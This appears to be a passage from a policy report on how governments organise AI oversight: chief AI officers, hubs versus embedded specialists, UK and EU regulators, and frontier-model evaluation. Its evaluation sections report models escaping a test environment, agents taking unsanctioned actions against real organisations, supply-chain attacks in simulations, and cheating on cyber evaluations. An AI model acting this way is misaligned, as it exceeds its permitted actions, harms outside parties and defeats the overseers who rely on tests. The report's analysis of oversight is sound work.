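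But 18F was itself a hub, and it spread skills by sending its people to work alongside agency staff. Its record supports having skilled people in every agency, but it doesn't show that agencies would have acquired them on their own. Agencies also lose those skills when the people leave. The Biden administration brought at least 200 AI specialists and supporting staff into the government, and Langevin notes that many were still on probation, and so easy to dismiss, when the 2025 layoffs began.

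### What agencies had to do from 2024

The largest attempt to place responsibility for AI inside every agency began with President Biden's executive order of October 2023. OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), usually called M-24-10, set out agencies' duties under the order. Each agency had 60 days, until May 27, 2024, to name a chief AI officer, and 180 days to publish either a plan for complying with the memo or a statement that it neither used nor expected to use the kinds of AI covered.

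OMB required more of the 24 major agencies covered by the Chief Financial Officers Act, a 1990 law that gives it extra authority over their finances. Their chief AI officers had to hold a senior executive rank, and each agency had to set up an AI governance board. Any agency could make an existing official, such as its chief information officer, the chief AI officer if that person had significant AI expertise.

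As the law firm Benesch pointed out, the memo covered only agencies' own AI, so the FTC's casework was outside its scope. The record of chief AI officers is therefore evidence of how well embedding works for the government's own AI, but it is little help in judging whether to embed specialists in a regulator.

### Who became chief AI officers

Wang, Suzgun and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates*, checked what 266 agencies had done by October 20, 2024. The mostly Stanford team searched agency websites, AI.gov and search engines, as a member of the public might. They reconstructed OMB's template for the compliance plans from phrases that several agencies had copied, and scored each plan on 18 items. They also read the agencies' 2025 budget requests and interviewed a group of chief AI officers, who stayed anonymous.

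Only 80 of the 266 agencies, or 30 percent, had publicly named a chief AI officer. That figure understates compliance, because many of the 266 are bureaus inside larger departments, and some agencies may have given OMB a name without publishing it. Of the 35 largest agencies, 33 had named someone.

The bigger problem was whom agencies appointed. Of the 80 officers, 71 (89 percent) held the role on top of an existing main job, most often chief information officer, followed by chief data officer. Only the Justice Department appointed someone from outside the government, a professor of computer science and public affairs. Forty-five of the 80 had identifiable technology experience outside government, but only a minority of those 45 had worked mainly on AI. Three of the 80 held doctorates in computer science. One interviewee thought that even the council of chief AI officers knew too little about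 AI.

Few chief AI officers had much money. About a third of the 266 agencies mentioned AI in their budget requests, and only 18 clearly asked for funds for the chief AI officer. Outside the Defense Department, the average request for the officer's operations was about $270,000, which would probably pay for one or two senior employees. Twenty agencies asked for staff to support the officer, and all except Defense asked for between one and nine people.

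The Defense Department requested $435 million for its Chief Digital and AI Officer, about 1,600 times the average at other agencies. That money was for AI projects and for running the office, so the comparison exaggerates the difference in oversight. It suggests that a chief AI officer gets a large budget when the agency also wants that person to build AI systems. The Transportation Department, which oversees the safety of aircraft and cars, asked for $552,000 for the AI work its officer led.

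Several officers told the Stanford team that dual-hatting had helped them meet short deadlines because they already knew the agency's systems and data. Some thought a small agency didn't have enough AI work for a full-time officer. Dual-hatting is a sensible way to avoid paying a full-time specialist for occasional work, but it gives the agency part-time AI expertise only if the person with two jobs is a specialist. Officers in larger agencies admitted that a full-time post would be better, since questions from Congress, auditors and the press were taking up their time.

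### Embedding on paper, or embedding without money

Critics argue that agencies have embedded specialists in name only. Jules Polonetsky, a former chief privacy officer at technology companies who founded the Future of Privacy Forum, warned that the new posts "can just be for show" without staff, tools and authority, according to Axios' *A chief privacy officer's view of CAIOs* (2024). The 42 compliance plans that agencies published support this criticism. Of these, 37 mentioned a governance body, but only nine explained how the agency was putting its safeguards for generative AI into practice. Five agencies planned to create an AI team and seven to expand one. Wang and colleagues feared a culture of "compliance theater", in which officials follow the rules without changing much.

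Defenders can reply that the mandate came without money and that agencies still complied with it more often than with earlier ones. The Commerce Department's plan described AI governance as "broadly unfunded". Two-thirds of the published plans reported barriers, commonly a shortage of money, staff or computing infrastructure. Only five of about 40 agencies, or 12 percent, had produced the earlier AI plans, the ones in which HHS listed its statutes. By October 2024, 30 of the 35 largest agencies, or 86 percent, had published the newer compliance plans or a statement that they didn't use AI.

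The jump from 12 to 86 percent overstates the improvement. The earlier group included 19 independent regulators, many of them small, while the later figure leaves out small agencies. Of all 86 parent agencies, 55, or 64 percent, had responded by October 2024. That is still far better than 12 percent, especially since the earlier plans were about 18 months overdue when the researchers looked for them. But the earlier plans covered agencies' powers to regulate AI and the later ones covered agencies' own AI, so the improvement doesn't show that agencies have become better at identifying their regulatory powers.

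Agencies under more pressure from the White House did more to comply. All 24 major agencies named an officer and published a plan, though five published late. Among the 11 other large agencies, nine named an officer and only six published a plan or a statement. Lawrence and colleagues saw a similar pattern after releasing their findings in December 2022, when several agencies published lists of AI uses that they were already required to make public. All but one of those agencies were covered by the 1990 law. The major agencies also have more staff, which could explain some of the difference. Still, the pattern suggests that embedded officers need a central office that checks on them.

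Both readings are partly right. Pressure from the centre can get agencies to publish a plan and name an officer, but publishing a plan doesn't require anyone to test a model. The Stanford researchers could measure formal compliance but not whether any AI system became safer. One of them, Daniel Ho, sat on the advisory committee that had recommended creating chief AI officers, so the team had no obvious reason to disparage the role.

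The government's 2024 effort also fell some way short of what advocates of embedding want, which is specialists who work with lawyers and programme managers every day, as the FTC's technologists are supposed to. Most agencies instead gave a senior official a second title. The record is good evidence that a mandate alone won't put expertise into agencies, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if agencies hired the experts.

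### What has changed since

OMB replaced the 2024 memo in April 2025. Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, blamed "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes" for agencies' slow adoption of AI (White House, 2025). The new memo kept the chief AI officers, governance boards and compliance plans, as well as impact assessments, testing and human oversight for the riskiest uses. Langevin compared the two memos and found that agencies now have more freedom in how they apply the safeguards.

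| Safeguard for the riskiest uses | 2024 memo | 2025 memo |
|---|---|---|
| Which uses count | "Rights-impacting" or "safety-impacting" | "High-impact" |
| Independent review | By the chief AI officer or an advisory board | By anyone in the agency who did not help develop the system |
| Monitoring | Continuous | On a schedule the agency sets |
| Telling the public | Notice in plain language | Agencies encouraged to consult users and the public |
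| People whom a decision harms | Notice, human review and a way to opt out | Remedies or appeals |

Agencies can also exempt small, time-limited pilots from the full set of safeguards if the chief AI officer approves and tracks them. The officer therefore has more discretion than before and less of a fixed role in reviewing systems. Much of this oversight now depends on whether the officer has staff who can tell a harmless pilot from a risky one.

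The plans that agencies published in late 2025 show how much that varies. The General Services Administration has an AI safety team that reviews possible high-impact uses. The Labor Department uses an assessment form to assign each use a risk category. The Court Services and Offender Supervision Agency, a criminal justice agency with few resources, was still writing its procedure for granting and tracking waivers. Langevin worries that an agency's resources, rather than the risks of its work, will decide how well it governs its AI.

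The officers' seniority and backgrounds may be changing as well. *From governance to execution in federal AI policy* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026) identified 17 members of the Chief AI Officers Council under Biden and nine under Trump. It found that 89 percent of the Trump-era members had come from another government job, compared with 19 percent of the Biden-era members, and concluded that agencies will now value officers more for getting systems into use than for overseeing them. The memos support that conclusion better than the membership data do, because the two lists include secretaries of state Antony Blinken and Marco Rubio, and the Trump-era list includes Jonathan Mayer, the Justice Department's outside appointee, who left in early 2025.

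Turnover among chief AI officers is easier to see. GovCIO Media's *Who's in Charge of AI and SI at Top Federal Agencies*, updated on October 19, 2026, lists the chief AI officer as unknown at six of the 25 agencies it covers, including Justice, Homeland Security and Energy, and as acting at seven more. Some of the six may have an officer whose name isn't public. Titles are also changing because a September 2026 executive order told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and the Treasury now has a chief SI officer.

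Some chief AI officers still hold other posts. The FTC's chief AI officer, Marco Peraza, is also its acting chief information officer and its chief data officer. GovCIO Media's *Why Federal Tech Leaders Are Wearing Many Hats* reported a survey in which 30 percent of the chief data officers who replied had also served as chief AI officer in 2025, but the response rate was 12 percent, so that is about seven people. A few agencies have moved away from combining the roles. The FDA, for example, named its first chief AI officer in 2025 and now has a deputy commissioner for technology and AI.

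The council has also lost its chair, Greg Barbaccia. *Greg Barbaccia to return to Palantir after leaving government* (Robles, DiMolfetta and Kelley, 2026) reported his departure in July, after thousands of technologists had left the government. The Agriculture Department shows that keeping the same officer isn't enough. Its chief AI officer has held the job since 2023 and is also its chief data officer. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reported that in October 2026 one of the department's IT officials called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts. OMB still requires human oversight of high-impact AI, and a chief AI officer can't provide it without people to do the checking.

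## The case for combining a hub with placed specialists

Few people who have run or studied these teams want only a hub or only embedded specialists. The Federation of American Scientists wants a very strong centre but still advises agencies to keep their own permanent teams. Langevin wants agencies to judge their own risks, but with a common procedure. The mixed position's rule is to pool scarce skills that any one agency rarely needs, and to place in each agency the skills it needs every day. A placed specialist may be the agency's own employee or someone on secondment, meaning they are posted there temporarily while still employed by another body.

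The central pool should include experts on whether a model can help design a virus, while the agency should have someone who can read a vendor's test results and knows what a claims clerk does when a warning appears on the screen.

In the imaginary government of 24 agencies, combining a hub with placed staff takes the fewest posts if an outsider needs twice as long as an insider to do the same work. Each agency needs eight skills. Six are narrow, and an agency needs each of them a tenth of the time. The other two are general, an agency needs each of them half the time, and one person can have both. Placing everyone in the agencies takes 24 generalists and 144 narrow experts, or 168 posts. Pooling everyone in the hub takes 77. Placing the generalists, who would be busy full time, and pooling the narrow experts takes 53. If outsiders need no extra time, the mix takes as many posts as the hub,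 but a good generalist inside the agency also saves the visiting expert time by having the right files and people ready.

General-purpose models are another reason for having a centre. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, described the problem to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). If a company builds a medical device on such a model, the medicines regulator can tell the developer what to fix for medical devices, but it can't get the same fault fixed for the model's other users. Florian Ostmann of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, added that it would be inefficient for every regulator to approach companies separately and ask for information in its own format.

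The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) proposed a similar division. Sector regulators would keep their powers and get more money and expertise. The AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, would become an independent technical body that shared tools, information and perhaps staff with them. It would not become a regulator, because developers might then stop trusting it.

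### Who hires, pays, manages, signs and decides

Hiring is the easiest decision for a hub and other offices to share. An office with no technical staff can't tell a skilled candidate from one who just speaks well. GSA's guide therefore recommends that an agency's central technical experts help choose the AI staff its other offices employ, and look after their training and careers. The US Tech Force applies a similar idea across the government by recruiting technologists centrally for agencies.

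It is harder to decide who should pay for the placed specialists. If the agency pays, its managers can cut the post in a bad year, and an office under audit may be paying its own auditor. GSA advises executives to fund AI according to how much it helps their office's goals. That suits a team building a claims tool, but an official who gains nothing from having the tool checked would pay for very little checking. If the hub pays, the post survives the agency's budget cuts, but agency managers may treat the specialist as free extra staff. The safest arrangement is probably a fixed budget for the hub's pooled testers and, in each agency, a budget for specialists that the offices they check can't control.

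A line manager sets a specialist's daily work and writes their appraisal, but the agency and the hub can split these jobs. The agency's manager knows which system matters this month, so the agency can set priorities. But a claims director with no technical background can't tell whether a test was done well, and may give an auditor a poor appraisal because the result was awkward. Hub staff can judge the quality of the work, so they can write the appraisal, though the specialist then has two bosses.

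A finding and a decision need separate signatures. The tester signs a statement of fact, for example that a fraud detector missed 30 of 50 frauds, and an official with legal authority signs the decision to keep using it. This keeps the official from softening the finding and the tester from making decisions about a benefits programme without legal authority.

One side also needs the final say when the agency and the hub disagree. Usually that should be the agency, because it holds the legal power, but its head should have to explain the decision in writing. Matt Clifford, who wrote the British government's AI action plan, suggested nearly the opposite if regulators proved too cautious. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, he thought the government could let a central body license trials of AI products that override sector rules, and make that body liable for all the related risks. His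 aim was to speed up innovation, but tying power to liability makes sense for safety too, because whoever overrules the other side should have to answer for the result.

### A year on secondment

Suppose a model-testing hub lends one of its staff, Maya, to a medicines regulator for a year. The hub pays her and writes her appraisal, the regulator decides what she works on, and the other terms of the loan are not written down.

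For three months Maya mostly reads. Then a company applies to sell software that screens photographs of moles for cancer, built on a large developer's general-purpose model. Maya asks how often it misses cancers on dark skin. The company has not checked, and her new colleagues are very glad to have her there.

In June the hub gets early access to a new frontier model and has two weeks to test it. Her old manager wants her back for those two weeks, but the regulator has to give the mole company an answer in the same period. Her new manager sets her priorities, but her old one will write her appraisal. She goes back to the hub, and the regulator misses its deadline.

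The worst moment comes in September, when the regulator's lawyers are trying to find out whether the developer's model is unreliable on dark images. Maya tested the model the year before under a voluntary agreement and saw confidential results showing that it was. If she tells the lawyers, the developer may stop giving the hub access to its models, but if she keeps quiet, she has to watch her colleagues search for something she already knows. The Tony Blair Institute wanted to protect this kind of access by keeping testers separate from regulators, but a tester seconded to a regulator still faces the conflict.

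By November Maya thinks the regulator should refuse the application, but its managers want to approve it with a warning label, and they do. Her hub manager worries that people will assume the hub agreed. When Maya returns to the hub in December, the regulator loses most of what it has learned about testing.

An agreement signed in January could have prevented much of this. The hub could have promised not to recall her, and the regulator could have written half of her appraisal. She could have trained a permanent colleague from the first month. The regulator could also have kept her off any case involving a developer whose confidential results she had seen. That last rule could exclude her from many cases, though, because there are only a handful of frontier developers and an experienced tester has probably seen most of their models.

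### The hub that British regulators asked for

The British government's Office for AI commissioned a study of what regulators wanted. For *Common regulatory capacity for AI*, Aitken, Leslie and colleagues (2022) interviewed staff at regulators of different sizes and sectors on behalf of the Alan Turing Institute and piloted a survey of regulators' readiness for AI. According to Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm that reviewed the study, the researchers had to compile their own list of regulators because no complete one existed. The list ranged from the Bank of England to the Farriers Registration Council, which regulates people who shoe horses.

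Regulators of every size thought they weren't ready. They were short of money, skills and senior leaders who understood AI, and they found it hard to attract and keep specialists. They also had no common vocabulary for the technology. According to Gilbert + Tobin, they agreed unanimously that a single AI regulator was not the solution. They didn't want a support unit inside central government either, because it could threaten their independence. Their existing forums covered only some regulators and lacked secure funding.

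The Alan Turing Institute team therefore proposed an AI and Regulation Common Capacity Hub. A politically independent institution would host the hub, regulators would join voluntarily, and small regulators could use it as easily as large ones. The hub would map risks and gaps in the rules, train staff, build shared tools and help regulators share people. The study's example was PEReN, a French centre whose data scientists work for the regulators of digital platforms.

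Interviews can show what regulators want but not whether such a hub would work. Regulators have a reason to oppose a new body that might take over their powers. The researchers had an interest too, because they wanted a respected centre of excellence in AI to run the hub, and the Turing Institute fits that description. A voluntary hub would also share a weakness with 18F, since the regulators that most need help might never ask for it.

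In its 2023 white paper, the UK government cited the study and accepted much of its diagnosis, but announced that it would at first run the central functions itself, including a team to monitor risks that cross sectors and support small regulators without AI expertise. It left open whether an independent body might take over later. This was close to the arrangement regulators had told the researchers they didn't want, and Ostmann, who had worked on the study, reminded the Lords committee that the call for independence came from the regulators themselves.

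In *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), the UK government announced a steering committee that included regulators, and £10 million to build regulators' AI skills. Thomas and Krook, in *What does the government’s white paper consultation response mean*, welcomed the money but thought regulators would need more. They also reported that the Turing Institute was turning its study into a self-assessment tool. The Tony Blair Institute compared the £10 million with the £400 million the government had allocated to the AI Safety Institute until the end of the decade. It also warned that an earlier central body, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, was supposed to become independent and never did.

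More recently, the government has shifted the work back towards the regulators. MLex's *UK setting up AI assurance fund, investing in regulatory capability* (2025) reported £2.7 million to build their skills. In the UK government's *How will regulators support safe AI-powered innovation*, ministers asked 19 regulators to each publish a plan and report on it every year. Neither measure creates the shared, independent pool that the regulators had asked for.

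### Four regulators answering one question

Britain's competition, data protection, communications and financial regulators tried a smaller version of a hub themselves. In April 2024 their joint body, the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), opened the AI and Digital Hub, a one-year pilot that gave free, informal advice to companies whose AI or digital product fell under at least two of the four regulators. Policy and legal staff from each regulator did the work, without a pool of technical experts. One lead regulator drafted each answer, and every regulator involved had to approve it.

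The DRCF's *Laying the foundations for cross-regulatory innovation support* (October 2025) reports that 30 companies and other organisations applied, nine received full answers and 11 received partial help. The target was eight weeks (56 days), but accepted applications took 93 to 169 days. Applicants often needed help working out what to ask, some regulators were still writing the relevant guidance, and each regulator had its own procedure for approving advice.

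The pilot cost just under £1.27 million, including set-up and marketing, or about £63,000 for each applicant it helped. The per-applicant figure somewhat overstates the cost of that help, because the hub also published eight anonymised case studies for other companies to use. One applicant said that if it had not received the advice, it would have launched in Britain without knowing which rules applied.

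A board of directors from the DRCF's four regulators met every fortnight and settled problems quickly. Staff saved time by clarifying the question first and sharing early drafts. Independent evaluators recommended sorting simple queries from complex ones, allowing more than eight weeks for the complex ones, and continuing on a modestly larger scale with short joint projects alongside the advice. The DRCF (2025) then received £800,000 from the government to develop a searchable library of digital rules, which doesn't need four regulators to agree on each answer.

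Advising a willing start-up is far easier than ruling against a company that will fight back, so this is weak evidence about oversight, but it is useful evidence about how long regulators take to approve something jointly. If four regulators on good terms needed three to five and a half months to approve non-binding advice, a joint finding against a large developer would probably take longer.

### How the European Union divides the work

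The EU's AI Act sets up a mixed design that divides supervision between the AI Office in Brussels and national authorities. If a bank scores loan applicants with software built on a general-purpose model, authorities in the bank's country supervise the software and the AI Office supervises the model.

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models on August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, require access to it and order the company to fix problems, according to Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. It can also have a model taken off the market. Members of the public, companies that build on the models and whistleblowers each have their own channel for complaints to the AI Office. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover. But the Office's evaluation unit had only 36 people when the powers took effect, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act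 enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. In October, Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, was still reporting criticism of the pace and resources of enforcement.

Each member state decides how to organize its own oversight. Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2025), in *ADAPT Centre Contribution on Implementation of the EU AI Act*, set out the choice for Irish officials. Spain has a single AI regulator, which can build up expertise in one place and give companies a single point of contact. Ireland has relied on its existing sector bodies. Lewis and colleagues listed 18 kinds of product covered by EU safety law and the nine Irish bodies responsible for them, with responsibility for one kind still undecided. For example, the Health and Safety Authority covers lifts and machinery, and the Road Safety Authority covers cars. Ireland's lift inspectors already know lifts but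 have to learn about AI, whereas an AI agency would have to learn about lifts. Lewis and colleagues thought that the Irish approach offered better sector knowledge but would be harder to coordinate, and suggested a formal forum for digital regulators if Ireland did not want a single authority.

Neither model works until a government sets it up, which can take longer than planned. Gao reported that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 EU member states had told the Commission which authority would be their single point of contact.

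The EU has moved some power to the centre. The digital omnibus on AI, a law amending the AI Act, was published on July 24, 2026 and came into force later that month (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). The AI Office now supervises AI systems as well as models when the same company developed both, with exceptions for law enforcement, border management, the courts and financial institutions (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The Office also gained authority over AI built into very large online platforms and search engines, while national authorities still supervise AI covered by certain product-safety laws and some high-risk uses (CADE, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*).

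If a developer offers the public a chatbot built on its own model, the AI Office supervises the chatbot. If a small retailer builds a chatbot on the same model, the retailer's national authority supervises it. The national authorities' work has also become somewhat less urgent, because the omnibus postponed the main duties they will enforce. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the rules for the high-risk uses listed in the Act will start in December 2027 instead of August 2026.

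### Who answers when something goes wrong

The main objection to a mixed design is that it can leave nobody accountable. The agency can say that the hub tested the system, and the hub can say that it only gave advice. This is why GSA's guide warns against lending out data scientists. Ostmann described a similar danger to the Lords, that each regulator assumes another is dealing with a risk when none is.

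In July 2026 two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who had led work on the AI Act in the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of it from a company blog post, Gao reported. This was partly bad timing, because the Commission's enforcement powers took effect only days later. But a dangerous answer from the retailer's chatbot could cause similar confusion today. The national authority can examine the chatbot, but if the fault is in the model, it needs the AI Office, and each may wait for the other.

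Defenders of a mixed design can reply that simpler arrangements also leave gaps. The single central team that ran Login.gov misled its customers for years. Britain relied on separate regulators, and Birtwistle told the Lords that none of them covered recruitment, where employers already use AI to sift applicants. Accountability requires a named person or body for each decision, and a mixed design can provide that as well as any other. The DRCF pilot had a lead regulator for every answer, and the omnibus lists which systems Brussels oversees.

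The reply is right in principle, but the list is hard to draw up. The EU had to redraw its own two years after the AI Act came into force, and the new one still depends on facts that can change quickly. If the developer of the public chatbot replaced its own model with a rival's, the chatbot could pass from the AI Office to a national authority, even though its users would see the same product. Unless someone has decided in advance which authority keeps an open investigation, the company could leave one supervisor's jurisdiction before the next is familiar with the case.

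## Who can evaluate frontier models

The EU's 36 model evaluators can demand access to a company's model, while government evaluators in the UK and US mostly have to ask. After that, they all do much the same work, in roughly seven steps. Most of these steps cost the same however many agencies use the results, so if ten agencies each test the same model, the government pays for those steps ten times.

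### The steps of an evaluation

Before testing starts, the testers and the developer agree on which version of the model the testers will see, for how long, who may read the results and whether the government may publish them. A single hub would need five such agreements to cover five developers, while ten agencies negotiating separately would need 50. NIST, CAISI's parent institute, first reached agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to receive major new models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. AI Law Wiki (2026) reports that the newer agreements let government evaluators work in classified environments.

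The testers then need a safe place to run the model, one that keeps thieves out and, when the model works as an agent that runs commands and uses software tools by itself, keeps the model in. Britain's AI Security Institute failed to contain AI agents in 2026, when they took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber test. The institute later investigated why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software the target relies on. It has since tightened its test environment and acknowledges that there is more to do. The institute is one of the best-funded testing teams in the world, and ten smaller teams with ten environments would probably do worse.

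Computing is another expense. Agents do better when they can work for longer, and the UK institute found that a tight limit on computing can make a model look less capable than it is. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports the institute's warning that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive".

Repeated attempts also cost money, but they matter because even a rare success can be dangerous. If a model can break into a certain kind of network on 5 percent of its attempts, testers who let it try 10 times have a 40 percent chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of seeing at least one success. With 60 attempts, the chance is 95 percent (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). If six agencies run 10 attempts each, the chance that at least one of them sees a success is still 95 percent. But each agency has a 60 percent chance of seeing none, and an agency that sees none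 will conclude that the model is harmless unless the six compare their results.

Someone also has to write the tests and keep them secret, because models learn the answers to tests that circulate widely. CAISSI and Scale AI, a company that builds AI evaluations, announced a partnership in February 2025, and the government chose chemistry as their first subject. Their test, DualChem, came out 20 months later, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). It has 600 realistic questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale ran about 30 frontier models on it. They generally answered about half the questions correctly, and the best answered about two-thirds correctly. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question was risky.

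The 600 questions cost the same to write whether one agency uses them or ten do. Tests also need upkeep. The AI Security Institute found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, so its staff have to check how a model got its score as well as the score itself.

Subject experts decide what to ask a model and what the results mean. A model that answers two-thirds of chemistry questions correctly might be useless to a poisoner if it always fails at the one step a novice can't work out alone. If it gets that step right, it might be dangerous. A chemist can tell which is the case, but a software engineer usually can't. Governments classify some of what they know about which steps are hard in making biological and nuclear weapons, so experts in those fields need security clearances, as do colleagues who read their notes.

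Evaluators have to report the same findings in several versions. The developer needs enough detail to fix a fault, ministers need to know how serious it is, and the public version has to leave out anything that would help an attacker.

The last step is to retest the model after the developer changes it and warn the people it could harm. In April 2026 the British institute tested Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had held back because it was so good at finding unknown software flaws. City AM's *AI security officials test Anthropic cyber threat* reported that the institute found it the most capable model at cyberattacks it had evaluated, and the first to complete its cyber range, a simulated network that a model has to break into. techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026) reported that finance chiefs from the Bank of England and the Treasury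 arranged to discuss the threat to the financial sector, and that the government wrote an open letter to business leaders. The institute could measure the model's skill, but bank supervisors know much better which banks' systems are weak.

The table shows what would happen if ten agencies each evaluated the same model.

| Step | Cost with ten agencies instead of one hub | Agency knowledge or clearance |
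|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the developer | Ten times as many agreements | Little |
| Secure access | Ten environments to build and guard | Clearance, for classified tests |
| Computing | Up to ten times as much, if they repeat one another's runs | None |
| Test design | Ten sets of tests, unless they share | Needed for tests on weapons and infrastructure |
| Subject experts | About the same, if each agency covers its own subject | Essential, often with clearance |
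| Reporting | Ten reports on one model | Some, to judge how serious a finding is |
| Follow-up | Depends on how many sectors are at risk | Essential |

### What CAISSI and the British institute can do

CAISI's budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News. If it spent all of that on staff at $250,000 a year each, it could employ 40 people. Its testing team is probably smaller, since it also has to pay for computing and some of its staff have left. OpenAI, whose models CAISI tests, has urged policymakers to give the agency more money.

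The centre's published work includes two pre-release evaluations done with the British institute in late 2024, of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. In July 2026 it assessed two open-weight Chinese models, GLM-5.2 on its own and Kimi K3 with the British institute. The two bodies found that Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models at cyberattacks. The centre has since stopped publishing its results. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that the centre's early agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI never required it to publish its findings. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that NIST also opened a separate platform in July 2026 that grades models in selected areas on exclusive data.

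Britain's AI Security Institute has a larger budget and says it has priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing. By the end of 2025 it had tested more than 30 frontier systems, according to the Longterm Wiki's summary of its annual review. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026).

With these resources the institute does a much wider range of work. In 2026 it has tested whether models would sabotage safety research, whether they admit to being AI when asked, and how well AI companies' own monitoring systems catch a misbehaving model. It found in simulations that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than the company's earlier models.

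It is harder to find a release that the institute's findings changed. The clearest evidence of influence concerns safeguards. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both described, in October 2025, working with the British and American centres to evaluate and strengthen their safeguards. This work improved the companies' defences, but in neither case did a government test delay a launch. Anthropic itself decided to hold Mythos back, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra after the institute had tested it. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that the institute's first public review of its results, which drew on two years of testing, found safeguards improving but every system it had tested still vulnerable.

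The institute's influence on ministers is easier to see. On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee about a letter in which the institute said, with great uncertainty, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. He wants the G20 countries to agree on an AI compact in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Ten regulators with a few testers each would have found it harder to agree on a conclusion and get the prime minister to repeat it.

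But even a well-funded hub can lose access to models. On September 1, 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without first giving it to the British institute. According to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the Financial Times called this the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch, and said that comparable American organisations did get access. Anthropic gave no public explanation. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that some people in Britain feared only Washington would get to review frontier models in future. The Cabinet Office replied that the institute was still working closely with Anthropic and had just tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns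 of catastrophe*.

If the FT's account is right, a company's ties to its home government affect access more than the testers' skill or budget. Splitting the institute among British regulators would have done little to help, because each would have had less to offer Anthropic in return for access.

### Classified tests under Executive Order 14409

On June 2, 2026, President Trump ordered a second American testing process, run mostly by security agencies and limited to advanced cyber capability. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave three agencies 60 days to design it: the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American signals intelligence, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks. They had to consult NIST, among others, but the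 order doesn't mention CAISI.

The agencies write classified benchmarks and set a threshold, and a model that meets it becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting CISA and White House officials. A developer can volunteer a covered model for up to 30 days of government testing before it goes to "trusted partners", which are organisations that the government helps to choose and that get early access so they can strengthen their defences. These partners may get the model some time before the public does.

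The White House said in August that it had finished the detailed framework on time, but hasn't published it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, citing people briefed on the framework, that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks but doesn't clearly define either. During the review, the government has to keep the models in high-security environments, limit which employees can use them and log who does. Officials from several parts of the administration, rather than a single office, do the reviewing. The White House encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to release, which gives testers something near the real product but leaves developers little time to fix what the testers find.

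The framework leaves out open-weight models. This is a large gap, because the AI Security Institute found that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at cyberattacks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If the government finds an alarming hacking skill in a closed model in August, anyone might be able to download an open model with a similar skill by the following March. CAISI can still test that model after its release, as it did with GLM-5.2, but nobody can recall it.

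The order also created no power to stop a release, and it expressly rules out reading its testing provisions as authority for a mandatory licence. Less than two weeks later, the administration used export controls to freeze Anthropic's top models anyway, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026). Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, called export controls very poorly suited to the purpose because they kept the models from allied governments just when those governments needed them for cyber defence. A testing team's precise description of a danger is of limited use if officials can respond only with a poorly targeted tool.

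The Congressional Research Service raised practical concerns before the framework existed. Developers can decline to take part, and 30 days may be too short to find a risk. The order relies on existing budgets and doesn't make clear who will do the technical work. Any hub would also collect sensitive details about models in federal systems, which gives attackers a reason to target those systems.

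### The argument over secrecy

Officials classified the benchmarks and the threshold under the order, but the framework isn't classified. In Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), a White House official said this didn't oblige the government to publish it. There are better reasons for secrecy. A published cyber test would soon turn up in the next model's training data. A developer that knew the threshold could train a model to score just under it, and attackers would want a list of the skills that worry the NSA most. Developers also hand over trade secrets, and they may refuse if they think the secrets will leak.

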